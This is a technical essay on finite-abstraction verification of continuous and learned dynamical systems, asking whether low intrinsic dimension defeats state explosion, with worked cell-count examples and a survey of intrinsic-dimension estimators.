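# Low intrinsic dimension of learned dynamics, and whether state explosion is overstated

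## What is state explosion, and why might low-dimensional dynamics avoid it?

State explosion is the exponential growth in the number of states a verifier must handle as a system gains variables or components. The name comes from model checking, which Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France independently introduced in 1981. A model checker takes a finite model of a system, such as a circuit or a communication protocol, and a formal statement of what the system must do. It searches all the model's states and, if the statement fails, usually returns a run that violates it.

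*Model Checking*, the 2007 Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, explains state explosion by noting that n processes running in parallel, each with m states, can have m^n joint states, and that an n-bit counter has 2^n. Complexity theory shows that the problem is unavoidable in the worst case, but systems are often easier to check in practice. In 1987 McMillan, a graduate student, realised that a compressed way of storing sets of states would let model checkers handle much larger systems. This made it possible to verify some examples with more than 10^20 states, and later refinements raised this to more than 10^120. The compression works because circuits and protocols are regular.

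Robots, vehicles and the neural networks that steer them have continuous states, so a verifier commonly divides their state space into cells. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Some people argue that this growth is overstated too, because real environments and trained networks use only a few of the dimensions available to them. They draw on the manifold hypothesis from machine learning, which holds that high-dimensional data lie on or near a set of much lower dimension.

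### Finite abstractions and sound answers

A transition system consists of a set of states, a subset in which the system may start, and a rule for which states can follow which. When the states are lists of real numbers, there are infinitely many, and no search can visit them all. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia et al., 2026) describes the usual remedy of searching finitely many groups of states, called cells, instead. The cells form a finite abstraction of the system if they meet two conditions. First, every state must lie in some cell, and every starting state in a starting cell. Second, if the real system can move in one step from a point in cell A to a point in cell B, the abstraction must have a transition from A to B.

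The abstraction therefore contains every path of the original system, as can be shown one step at a time. The real system begins in a starting cell. Whenever it is in a cell that the abstraction can reach, its next move takes it to a cell to which the abstraction has a transition, so it stays within the reachable cells. If none of these cells touches an unsafe state, no real path can touch one either. In *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*, Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025) express this inference as an inclusion of sets, in which the true trajectories lie within the abstract ones and so miss the unsafe set if the abstract ones do. A method with this property is sound, meaning that it never declares a system safe when an unsafe state is reachable under the stated assumptions.

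*Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2022) points out that an abstract model can be unsafe even when the real system is safe, because the abstraction adds paths that the system cannot follow.

Suppose a cart drives round a closed loop of corridor and corrects its own steering. Its distance from the centre line, in metres, is y, which starts at 0. At each step the controller halves the offset and a gust of wind adds some amount w between −1 and 1, so the next offset is 0.5y + w. The wind is a disturbance, meaning an input the controller doesn't choose, and a sound proof must allow for every value within its bounds. Suppose we divide the corridor's width into strips one metre wide, centred on 0, ±1, ±2 and so on. From the centre strip, the cart can get at most 1.25 metres out in one step, which is in the next strip. From that strip it can reach 1.75 metres, which is one strip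 further. This third strip ends at 2.5 metres, and even from its outer edge the cart can get no further out than 2.25 metres. The same is true on either side of the centre line, so the search finds no more strips after these five, which proves that the cart never strays more than 2.5 metres from the centre line. This is enough to show that the cart can't hit a wall at 3 metres, but it would raise a false alarm about a pole at 2.2 metres, because the cart's true limit is 2 metres.

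### Counting the cells

Narrower strips would clear the pole, but there would be more of them. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer mention the opposite extreme, an abstraction with a single cell, which contains every conceivable path and so can't be used to prove anything. Smaller cells make an abstraction more accurate but also larger, and how much larger depends on the number of variables. Cutting each of n axes into k bins gives k^n cells. Ten bins per axis make a thousand cells for three variables and 10^20 for twenty. Halving the bin width multiplies the count by 2^n, which is 8 for three variables and about a million for twenty.

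*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calculates that a grid with 101 values per axis has 10,201 points for two variables, more than 10^8 for four, and more than 10^12 for six. A robot arm usually needs at least two variables per joint, a position and a velocity, so an arm with six joints usually needs at least twelve. With twelve variables, the same grid has about 10^24 points. Abate and colleagues reported in 2022 that the largest model in the annual competition for verifying nonlinear systems had seven variables.

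Coarse grids do not solve the problem. Peper and colleagues tried to certify that a simple vehicle with three state variables, two for position and one for heading, would pass an obstacle and reach a goal. They used sixty bins per axis, or 216,000 cells. Their two fully sound ways of building the transitions certified only about 22% of the cells from which the vehicle actually succeeds. Much of the shortfall came from false loops, in which the abstraction allows the vehicle to stay in one cell forever. When they used proofs to remove those loops, the tighter of the two sound constructions certified 40%. This toy example suggests that assuming ten bins per axis, which simplifies the arithmetic, makes the method look better than it is.

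### Ambient and intrinsic dimension

All these counts use the ambient dimension, which is the number of coordinates used to write down the state. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent parameters needed locally to describe the set on which the states lie. A helix in ordinary space has ambient dimension 3 because each of its points has three coordinates, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because one number, the distance along the curve, is enough to locate a point on it. The intrinsic dimension would still be 1 if the helix sat in a space of a thousand dimensions. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) uses the helix as an example of a manifold, a set that looks locally like flat space of some fixed dimension although it may curve through a larger one.

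The gap between the two dimensions can be enormous when a system observes the world through a camera. *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) considers a film of a swinging pendulum in which each frame has 128 by 128 pixels in three colours, or 49,152 numbers. The pendulum has only two state variables, its angle and its angular velocity, and a single frame does not show the velocity.

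Chen and colleagues trained a network to predict such films. An encoder turns two consecutive frames into a vector of 8,192 or 64 numbers, and a decoder turns that vector into the next two frames. By the usual definition, this is a small world model, which is a network trained to predict how an environment changes, usually through a compressed latent state. Here the latent state is the vector between the encoder and the decoder. For the pendulum, dividing each axis into ten bins would give 10^49,152 cells over the pixels of one frame, 10^64 over the smaller latent vector, and 100 over the angle and velocity.

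Compression alone does not find the two variables. When Chen and colleagues shrank the latent vector directly to the true number of variables, training failed to converge. They had to estimate the dimension from the spacing of the larger latent vectors, then train a second network to compress those vectors to that dimension. Their estimates, rounded to the nearest even number, were right for every system whose physics they knew. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024), which used a different network, reports estimates of 2.17 for the pendulum and 4.02 for a double pendulum, against true values of 2 and 4.

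### The argument

Set out in steps, the case against state explosion runs as follows.

1. The states that a system visits lie on or near a set of intrinsic dimension d, and d is much smaller than the number of coordinates n.
2. A network trained on the system learns that set, so its latent states also lie near a set of low dimension.
3. An abstraction need only cover that set.
4. Therefore the number of cells grows exponentially with d, and not with n.

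The first premise is the manifold hypothesis applied to dynamics. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) attributes low-dimensional structure in data mainly to the constraints of physical laws. In one of its examples, a large collection of three-by-three-pixel image patches, each a point in nine dimensions, lay close to a two-dimensional surface. Many researchers think this structure is what allows neural networks to learn from high-dimensional data. According to *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026), researchers still dispute whether the hypothesis holds in general. The paper also shows that the common estimators of intrinsic dimension do not track the true dimension inside networks.

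*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) states the second premise almost word for word, saying that latent representations lie on manifolds of much lower dimension than the latent space, which in turn has a far lower dimension than the data.

The third premise has a practical precedent, since a verifier does not have to lay a grid over the whole state space in advance. *Smart abstraction based on iterative cover and non-uniform cells* (2024) describes a method that adds cells one by one as a search needs them, which avoids the uniform grid to which the exponential count applies. The conclusion then rests on how covering numbers grow. The least number of balls of radius r that cover a d-dimensional set grows roughly as (1/r)^d, with a constant that depends on the set's size and curvature.

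### The objection

The third premise is a problem because soundness requires a cell for every state the system can reach from its allowed starting states, under its allowed inputs and disturbances. These states form the reachable set. Data instead reveal the typical set, the states that make up nearly all of what the system visits in ordinary operation. If the system can leave the typical set and the abstraction has no cells outside it, the step-by-step reasoning behind a safety answer fails when the system leaves, and doesn't cover anything that happens afterwards. Peper and colleagues list covering too little of the state space as one of the four typical errors of inexperienced model-builders.

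More ordinary data will not necessarily expose the gap. Fefferman and colleagues judge how well a manifold fits by the average squared distance from the data to the manifold, with each state weighted by its probability. A state that occurs once in a million draws and lies one unit from the manifold adds only one millionth to that average. A manifold can therefore score very well while missing that state entirely. This is reasonable for a test of fit, but it makes the score dangerous to rely on in a proof of safety.

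Peper and colleagues ran into the same limit in verification. One of their constructions for the vehicle builds its transitions from random samples. If a transition never appears in the samples, they cannot tell whether it is impossible or just rare. After about 19 million draws, they could say with 99% confidence that the unseen transitions had a total probability below 1%. The draws were spread evenly over the whole state space, so they covered it more thoroughly than a log of normal operation would.

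Abate and colleagues also begin with samples, from which they train a network to imitate a system's dynamics. A solver then checks the error bound at every point of the domain, and they add any point that violates it to the training set. The result is sound because this check covers the whole domain, which the third premise would reduce to the region where the data lie.

A learned model's predictions can also leave the set of real states without any outside disturbance. When Chen and colleagues fed their network's predictions back into it, the versions with 64 and 8,192 latent numbers soon produced blurred or empty frames for the double pendulums. Passing the predictions through a vector of the true dimension kept them stable for much longer.

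### Three sets

How much the objection matters depends on how the typical set, the reachable set and the whole state space differ in a given system. The cart is simple enough that we can work out these differences exactly. Suppose a tracking system records three coordinates: distance along a 100-metre loop, sideways offset, and the height of the cart's centre, which stays at half a metre because the cart rests on the floor. The corridor is 11 metres wide and 10 metres high, and the cells are one-metre cubes.

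| Set | What it contains | Intrinsic dimension | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state space | every point in the corridor | 3 | 11,000 |
| Reachable set | a flat band, less than 2 metres either side of the centre line | 2 | 500 |
| Typical set, when the air is nearly always still | the centre line | 1 | 100 |

If a pillar stands 1.8 metres from the centre line, the cart can hit it after four full gusts in a row from the same side, which carry the cart to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and then 1.875 metres. Such a run may not appear in data recorded over months of still air. A verifier that covers only the 100 cells of the centre line, on the assumption that the cart never leaves them, will wrongly report that the corridor is safe. One that covers the 500 cells of the band will find the collision with less than a twentieth of the work needed for the full grid.

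The floor keeps the cart's height fixed in every possible motion, so a proof can drop that coordinate as long as the floor is one of its assumptions. The sideways offset is missing only because the weather was calm, and wind within the stated bound could still push the cart sideways. If gusts could also lift the cart, the reachable set would have all three dimensions, but a record made in still air would look the same.

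## Does the size of an abstraction follow the intrinsic dimension?

The size of the abstraction follows the intrinsic dimension for the cart, but the flat band and the centre line are about as simple as sets of dimension 2 and 1 can be. A low-dimensional set that is tightly folded or slightly thick needs far more cells than its dimension suggests.

### Covering a curved set

The covering number of a set, the least number of balls of radius ε that together contain it, is about 1/(2ε) for a segment of length 1, so halving ε doubles the count. Block, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Using Wasserstein Distances*, prove a general version for compact manifolds of dimension d, where compact means, roughly, bounded and with no missing edge. The covering number is at most

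(V/ω_d) · (π/2)^d · ε^(−d).

Here V is the manifold's d-dimensional volume, which is length for a curve and area for a surface, and ω_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The formula doesn't include the ambient dimension, and the case against state explosion depends on this. For example, a curve of length 1 has the same bound in three dimensions as in the 49,152 dimensions of the pendulum film.

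An abstraction needs more cells if they are cubes aligned with the original axes than if they are balls. A slanting segment of length 1 in n dimensions can pass through about √n/ε cubes of side ε. For the film, that is about 220 times as many as for a segment along one axis. The ambient dimension then affects the constant in the cell count, but still not the exponent.

The bound holds only when ε is smaller than the manifold's reach, which is the largest distance r such that every point closer than r to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius, because the centre is equally close to the whole circle. The reach is small if the manifold bends sharply, or if parts that are far apart along the manifold pass close to each other. For ε below the reach, Block and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, with d·16^(−d) in place of (π/2)^d. The two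 bounds differ by a factor of about 25^d/d, or roughly 20 billion when d is 8. Together they determine how fast the number of cells grows as the cells shrink, but they leave the number itself very uncertain.

The volume V can be enormous. For example, a thin wire that runs back and forth through a one-metre cube, with neighbouring passes a centimetre apart, makes 100 × 100 passes and is about 10,000 metres long. Its intrinsic dimension is 1, yet it enters every one of the million one-centimetre cells in the cube, so at this scale it needs as many cells as the solid cube. It needs a smaller share only when the cells are finer. With one-millimetre cells, it enters about ten million of the billion available.

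*Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) gives a condition that rules out such folding. It bounds the volume of a manifold of fixed dimension inside the unit cube in n dimensions by a polynomial in n if the reach grows faster than √n. This condition is strong because the cube's diagonal has length √n, so a manifold with such a large reach hardly bends within the cube. A lemma in *Denoising data using convex relaxations* (2026) bounds the covering number at coarse scales. The bound falls as the balls grow until their size is comparable to the reach, then stays constant.

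Some algorithms approximate an attractor, a set on which a system settles in the long run, by covering it with boxes. The algorithm in *A Set-Oriented Numerical Approach for Dynamical Systems with Parameter Uncertainty* (2016) starts with a single box, repeatedly splits every box in two, and uses test points to decide which boxes to discard. Its running time depends mainly on the dimension of the attractor, because boxes far from the attractor soon disappear. Even so, the computation becomes very time-consuming once that dimension exceeds four.

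Test points can miss a box that matters. *Provably convergent implementations of the subdivision algorithm* (2017) gives a version that avoids this problem. It overestimates the set of boxes that can lead into each box, so the boxes it keeps always contain the exact attractor. However, a safety proof must also cover the states the system passes through before it settles onto the attractor.

### An abstraction as a compressed message

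An abstraction must cover the states and also predict where each cell leads. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer account for both with rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies how short a compressed message can be for a given loss of accuracy.

Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer treat a trajectory of l successive states, generated from a random starting state, as the message. The encoder records only the cell in which the trajectory starts, and the decoder returns every path of the abstraction that begins in that cell. The rate is the logarithm of the number of cells. To compute the distortion, they take the trajectory in the decoder's output that is furthest from the true one, square the distance between them, divide by l, and average over all starting states. Because the abstraction is sound, the output always includes the true trajectory, so distortion measures how loose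 the abstraction is rather than how often it is wrong.

Their main theorem sets a floor under the distortion D that any abstraction with N cells can achieve. Rearranged, it has the form

N ≥ (K/D)^(n/2),

where n is the number of state variables and K depends on the dynamics, the starting distribution and l. Since D is a squared distance, reducing the typical deviation tenfold means reducing D a hundredfold, which multiplies the required number of cells by 10^n. This is the growth that a uniform grid shows, and the theorem proves that no cleverer partition of the state space can escape it at a fixed trajectory length.

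K grows with the trajectory entropy, which measures how widely the dynamics spread trajectories. The l states of a trajectory, written one after another, form a single point with nl coordinates. The set of all such points has only n dimensions, because the starting state determines the rest of the trajectory, but the dynamics stretch this set. The trajectory entropy is the entropy of the starting state plus the average logarithm of this stretching. If the stretching is the same everywhere and the starting states are uniform, the trajectory entropy is the logarithm of the set's volume. Doubling that volume then doubles the number of cells required, at least when the cells are small.

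Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer exactly solve a one-variable example, the doubling map. It takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole part, so 0.3 goes to 0.6 and then to 0.2. Its three-step trajectories form four straight segments in a cube, with a total length of √21, or about 4.6. The best abstraction cuts the segments into N equal pieces, and its distortion for l-step trajectories is 7(4^l − 1)/(36·l·N²). The tightest form of the theoretical lower bound is half of this.

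In the formula, the number of cells also depends on the length of the trajectories, which has nothing to do with dimension. Keeping D at 0.0001 takes about 640 cells when trajectories have five states, but about 14,300 when they have ten. Each extra step nearly doubles the number of cells, because the map doubles any small difference between two starting states. A chaotic system with one intrinsic dimension can therefore still need many cells when its trajectories are long.

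Stable systems behave in the opposite way. A system is exponentially stable if its distance from a resting point shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step, up to a constant factor. For such systems, Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer use nested shells around a small core as cells. Every trajectory moves inwards from shell to shell and then stays in the core.

The cart's sideways offset does this in still air, where it halves at every step. Suppose a system has ten coordinates that all halve this way and starts within 2 metres of its resting point. Ten shells, each half the radius of the last, leave a core about 2 millimetres in radius. That makes 11 cells, whereas filling the surrounding ten-dimensional cube with 4-millimetre cubes would take about 10^30. Over a long run, the system spends nearly all its time in the core, so the average deviation shrinks to the core's width. The theorem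 allows this because K can shrink towards zero as trajectories lengthen. But these cells don't help much with an obstacle near the start, where each cell is an entire shell.

If the state never changes, the abstraction only has to record the starting state, so the lower bound on its size is the same for every trajectory length l.

Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer built uniform grids for a nonlinear system with three variables, using between 10 and 100 bins per axis. The distortion was generally about a hundred times the theoretical lower bound. In three dimensions, a hundredfold difference in distortion corresponds to a thousandfold difference in the number of cells, although nobody has shown that an abstraction can reach the bound for this system.

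The theorem applies to autonomous deterministic systems, which have no inputs or disturbances, so it covers the cart in still air but not in wind. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer leave control inputs to future work. They also average distortion over starting states, and that average can be small even when the abstraction is very loose in a few cells. Such an abstraction remains sound, but one loose cell next to an obstacle is enough to cause a false alarm. The negative result also holds for abstractions that must be accurate everywhere. Their worst deviation is never smaller than the average, so they need at least as many cells as the theorem's lower bound.

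### Replacing n with m

The theorem also assumes that the state space has full dimension, meaning the possible states fill an n-dimensional region. Under the manifold argument, this assumption is false. We need to look at the proof to see what happens without it.

The proof starts from the smallest ball that contains the decoder's output. The squared distance from the true trajectory to the furthest trajectory in the output is at least the squared distance from the true trajectory to the ball's centre plus the square of the ball's radius. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer bound these two terms separately, the first with a generalised Shannon bound from *Lossy Compression of General Random Variables* (Riegler, Koliander and Bölcskei, 2021) and the second with a lemma they prove about covers. Both results hold for m-dimensional sets in an n-dimensional space, and the exponent in each contains m,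 not n. The proof sets m equal to n only because it assumes that the state space has full dimension.

Now suppose the states fill only an m-dimensional set, made up of finitely many smooth pieces, and trajectories never leave it. Each starting state still determines its whole trajectory, so the trajectories also form an m-dimensional set. The same steps then give N ≥ (K/D)^(m/2), with a new constant K. This bound requires the starting distribution to have a density on the smaller set, so that it does not concentrate on a few points. The bound is an inference from the proof, and Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer do not state it.

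A smaller lower bound on the number of cells allows a small abstraction but doesn't prove that one exists. To show that one does, suppose the dynamics stretch distances by at most a factor L, and divide the m-dimensional set into cells of diameter ε. After one step, the contents of a cell have diameter at most Lε, and the cells they touch have a combined diameter of at most (L + 2)ε. After any fixed number of steps, the bound is still a constant times ε, so the number of cells needs to grow only as ε^(−m), provided that the verifier can compute the transitions exactly. The constant can be large, however. With L equal to 2, the bound after four steps is 46ε.

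Results on ordinary compression agree with this exponent. Riegler and colleagues explain that, for a distribution spread regularly over an m-dimensional set, the lowest squared error achievable with N representative points falls as N^(−2/m). *Uniform Distribution on (n-1)-Sphere* (2024) gives an exponent for points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere in n dimensions, and it depends on n − 1, the dimension of the surface. *Rate-Distortion Dimension of Stochastic Processes* (Rezagah, Jalali and colleagues, 2016) extends the link between compression rate and effective dimension to random processes over time.

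Verification researchers already rely on the smaller exponent. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes building finite abstractions either on systems that already have few dimensions or on reduced models of larger ones. But there is a limit to how far a system can be reduced. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) points out that a single latent state can have several successors if the encoder uses fewer dimensions than the system needs.

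### When the set has thickness

The compression results describe the limit as the permitted error shrinks to zero. But real states rarely lie exactly on a manifold, and their deviations from it become noticeable when the cells are very small. A more realistic model is a tube, the set of all points within a given distance of a manifold.

A segment of length 1 in ten dimensions becomes a thin tube if it has a width of 0.02 in each of the other nine directions. Disturbances can easily produce such a tube. If nine offsets halve at every step and each receives a push of up to 0.005, they all stay within 0.01 of zero. Cubic cells of side 0.1 are wider than the tube, so ten of them can cover it. Cells of side 0.001 are much narrower, so covering the tube takes 1,000 along its length and 20 across each of the nine other directions, for a total of 1,000 × 20^9, or about 5 × 10^14.

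| Side of a cell | Cells to cover the tube | Cells to fill the unit cube |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10^10 |
| 0.02 | 50 | about 10^17 |
| 0.01 | 51,200 | 10^20 |
| 0.001 | about 5 × 10^14 | 10^30 |

The count grows as it would for a line until the side shrinks to 0.02. Halving the side again, to 0.01, multiplies the count by 1,024, or 2^10, as it would for a solid ten-dimensional object. The tube's count is still far smaller than the cube's, because the tube fills so little of the cube, but the exponent is now the ambient dimension. The same thing happens when researchers estimate dimension from data. Block and colleagues warn that, if a manifold has any thickness, every consistent estimator approaches the ambient dimension as the number of samples grows.

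Low dimension therefore lowers the exponent only when the cells are wider than the tube. The cells must also be smaller than the folds, as in the example of the wire in the box. If a set is both folded and thick, few or no cell sizes may meet both conditions.

The resolution a proof needs depends on how close the system comes to an unsafe state. If the nearest unsafe state is half a unit from the segment, cells of side 0.1 may be enough. If it is 0.015 from the centre of the tube, cells of that size can't separate safe states from unsafe ones, and the verifier has to resolve the tube's interior. The loss of accuracy from one step to the next means the cells must be finer still.

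### A parallel in reinforcement learning

The theory of cells that adapt to a problem is better developed in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions in different states and learns which actions bring the most reward. When states and actions are continuous, a common approach is to divide the space of state-action pairs into cells and learn a value for each one. The number of cells in a fixed grid again grows exponentially with the dimension. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an adaptive method that splits a cell only if the agent visits it often and expects a high reward there.

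The algorithm in *Adaptive Discretization in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Sinclair, Banerjee and Yu, 2021) starts with a single cell. In each state, the agent picks the cell with the highest optimistic estimate of future reward and takes an action from it. The algorithm splits a cell once the agent has visited it often enough that the statistical uncertainty in its value is smaller than the cell's diameter. The partition therefore becomes fine around promising actions and stays coarse elsewhere.

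The standard measure of success is regret, the total reward the agent loses over K episodes by not following the best policy from the start. For a space of covering dimension d, earlier methods had regret that grew as K^((d+1)/(d+2)). Cao and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Provably adaptive reinforcement learning in metric spaces*, were the first to replace d with the zooming dimension, z. To define it, they take the state-action pairs whose value is within a small margin of the best in that state, and count how many points fit into this near-optimal set if the points must be a certain distance apart. The zooming dimension is the exponent at which this count grows as the distance and the margin shrink together. In one of their illustrations, the near-optimal actions form a narrow band across a square, so d is 2 but z is 1.

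Sinclair and colleagues proved regret of order K^((z+1)/(z+2)) for a version of the algorithm that does not learn a model of its environment. They also proved that no algorithm can do better on the hardest problems, apart from logarithmic factors and the dependence on episode length. The algorithm does not need to know z in advance. *Adaptive Partitioning and Learning for Stochastic Control of Diffusion Processes* (2025) extends regret bounds of this kind to unbounded state spaces.

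This result supports the case against state explosion less than it seems to. The bound depends on a smaller dimension, z, that the algorithm finds for itself, but almost all of the reduction comes from the actions. Every state has a best action, so the near-optimal set has to extend over the whole state space, and Sinclair and colleagues prove that z is at least the dimension of the state space minus one. They found in experiments that the algorithms refined only the regions that the best policy visits, but could not turn this into a theorem. If the states fill only an m-dimensional set, the bound does depend on m, but only because someone has already supplied that set as the state space.

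A robot arm with twelve state variables and six motor commands has a covering dimension of 18. If we ignore constants, reducing its average regret per episode to 0.1 takes 10^20 episodes. In a favourable case that Sinclair and colleagues analyse, where the value of an action falls away smoothly from a single peak, z is at most 15, and the number of episodes drops to 10^17. At 11, the lowest value of z their theorem allows, it would still be 10^13.

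The guarantee also differs from a safety proof because it bounds the agent's total loss, with high probability, but not the loss in any particular episode. If z is 2 and a disastrous episode loses one unit of reward, a regret bound of K^(3/4) allows more than 30,000 disasters over a million episodes. A verifier could use the splitting method to refine its cells adaptively, but it would have to keep a sound transition for every coarse cell it does not split, including those the system almost never enters.

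### Cell counts by dimension

Replacing n with a smaller number helps only if that number is small enough, and how small it is for physical systems and trained networks has to be measured. The counts below assume a set that is neither folded nor thick at the scale of the cells, so ten bins per axis give 10^d cells. The times assume a verifier that handles a billion cells a second, one at a time, and do not apply to methods that avoid gridding the state space. The last column shows what happens if ten bins are too coarse and the verifier has to halve their width.

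| Intrinsic dimension d | Cells at ten bins per axis | Time at a billion cells a second | Cells at twenty bins per axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | a millionth of a second | 8,000 |
| 8 | 10^8 | a tenth of a second | about 2.6 × 10^10 |
| 20 | 10^20 | about 3,200 years | about 10^26 |
| 80 | 10^80 | about 3 × 10^63 years | about 10^104 |

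## How is intrinsic dimension estimated, and how wrong can the estimate be?

The d in those cell counts usually has to be estimated from a finite list of recorded states. Intrinsic dimension is a property of the support of the distribution that produced the data, roughly the set of all states the distribution can produce, and not of the list itself. Estimating it means inferring that set's shape from the sample, which is only possible if we assume some limit on how sharply the set bends. Without such a limit, no sample could rule out dimension 1, because, as Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, a curve can always pass through every point of a finite dataset, however many coordinates the points have.

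With a limit, the problem is easy in theory. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux cite a proof that the best possible estimator's worst-case chance of getting the dimension wrong shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. The proof assumes that the data lie exactly on a well-behaved manifold. Real data rarely do, which causes much of the difficulty described below.

### Counting close pairs

Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours within it on a line, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by 2^d in d dimensions. In 1983, Peter Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia used this to estimate dimension. Their method measures the distance between every pair of points and finds the fraction of pairs, C(ε), that are closer than ε, for several values of ε. The slope of log C(ε) plotted against log ε is the estimate, called the correlation dimension. For example, if 0.1% of pairs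 are within 0.1 of each other and 0.8% are within 0.2, doubling the radius has multiplied the count by 8, or 2^3, so the estimate is 3.

The formal definition takes the slope as ε shrinks to zero, but a finite sample has no pairs at the smallest distances, so the user has to pick a range of ε where the plot looks straight.

Binnie and colleagues note that the correlation dimension depends on how often the system visits each part of the set, as well as on the set's geometry. Suppose the cart spends 99% of its time exactly on the centre line and 1% scattered over the band around it. At small radii, nearly all the close pairs are on the line, so the slope tends to 1. But the verifier has to cover the whole band, which has dimension 2.

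### Two nearest neighbours

Elena Facco and colleagues introduced the two-nearest-neighbour method (TwoNN) in 2017. It needs only two distances per point, r₁ to the nearest neighbour and r₂ to the second nearest, and takes their ratio, μ = r₂/r₁.

Suppose the data are spread evenly over the small ball around a point that just reaches its second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in that ball. The ratio μ is greater than x exactly when the nearest neighbour lies in a smaller ball of radius r₂/x, which takes up a share (1/x)^d of the volume. Therefore

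P(μ > x) = x^(−d).

In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so the two distances are usually similar and their ratio, μ, is usually close to 1. *Curvature-Aware Radius Shrinkage for Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2026) points out that the distribution of μ depends on neither the local density of the data nor the ambient dimension.

It follows that ln μ has an average of 1/d, so with N points the estimate is

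d ≈ N / Σ ln μ_i.

Suppose five points have ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 2. Their logarithms are about 0.10, 0.18, 0.26, 0.41 and 0.69, which add up to 1.64, so the estimate is 5/1.64, or about 3.05. If the last ratio were 3 instead of 2, the estimate would drop to about 2.4.

Facco's original version fits a line instead, as *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) explains. For each ratio μ, let F be the fraction of ratios no larger than μ. The method plots −ln(1 − F) against ln μ and fits a straight line through the origin. The slope is the estimated dimension. The largest ratio must be left out because F is 1 there, which makes the logarithm infinite. With the same five ratios, the estimate is about 3.7.

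Five points are far too few, because the random error is roughly d/√N, which is more than 1 here. With 2,500 points, it is only about 2% of d. In large samples, the main errors come from assuming that the data fill each small ball evenly.

### Principal components and autoencoders

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and the variance along each one. If the data lie on a flat d-dimensional set, exactly d of these variances are above zero. On a curved set, counting the nonzero variances can give the wrong dimension. A helix is one-dimensional but spreads out in three directions, so PCA gives it a dimension of 3. Local PCA avoids this by applying PCA to each point and its nearest neighbours, where the set is almost flat, and averaging the results.

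Curvature and noise still leave some variance in the other directions, so the user needs a rule for which variances count as large. A common rule is to count every direction whose variance is more than 5% of the largest. Binnie and colleagues compared eight such rules, using 5,000 points and neighbourhoods of 80. For a helix, the average estimates ranged from 0 to 3. For a curved six-dimensional set in 36 coordinates, they ranged from 5.3 to 11.1. Local PCA also can't return a dimension higher than the number of neighbours it uses.

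An autoencoder consists of an encoder that compresses its input into a short latent vector, called the bottleneck, and a decoder that learns to reconstruct the input from it. To estimate dimension, researchers train autoencoders with bottlenecks of one number, two numbers and so on. The estimate is the smallest bottleneck size that reconstructs data not used in training well. Testing on new data matters because a flexible enough network could fit a curve through all its training points and seem to need only one number.

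The method can also overestimate. Chen and colleagues' networks failed to train when the latent vector had exactly the true number of variables, so someone using this method would conclude that the system needed more. Some sets need a bottleneck wider than their dimension even when training goes perfectly. The cart's centre line has dimension 1, but it's a closed loop, and any continuous map from a loop to a single number gives some pairs of different positions the same value. The decoder can't tell those positions apart, so the smallest bottleneck that works is 2.

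### Noise and scale

Dimension estimates depend on scale, as the tube's cell count did. For TwoNN, the scale is the distance between neighbouring points, which shrinks as the sample grows. On a segment of length 1, 50 random points are on average about 0.01 from their nearest neighbour. If noise moves each point by about that much in nine other directions, TwoNN's distance ratios reflect the noise at least as much as the segment.

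More data can therefore push the estimate towards the ambient dimension, as Block and colleagues warned. *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates* (2026) shows that, for TwoNN, the dimension of interest then appears only at intermediate scales. According to *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), the problem is to some extent ill-defined, because the support of noisy data has the same dimension as the ambient space. A dimension of 3 reported for noisy data is the dimension of an idealised set without the noise.

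Estimates can be wrong by more than a factor of ten. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) tested the estimators on spheres of known dimension, from 1 to 8, before measuring the dimension of a network's internal representations. Each test used 500 points in 32 coordinates, with noise of scale 0.05. TwoNN overestimated the dimension by factors of roughly 2 to 18, giving 18.7 for a true dimension of 1. The average error exceeded the 50% limit set beforehand, so Adly drew no conclusions from the network measurements.

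The one-dimensional case went so badly because the noise was much larger than the spacing between points, as a rough calculation shows. On a circle of radius 1, 500 points are on average about 0.006 from their nearest neighbour. Noise of 0.05 in each of 32 coordinates moves two points apart by about 0.4, more than 60 times as far. The high ambient dimension, which Adly partly blames, probably did harm here because each extra coordinate added noise. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux found that extra coordinates made no difference to noiseless data, and Schulte and Rügamer found little effect either.

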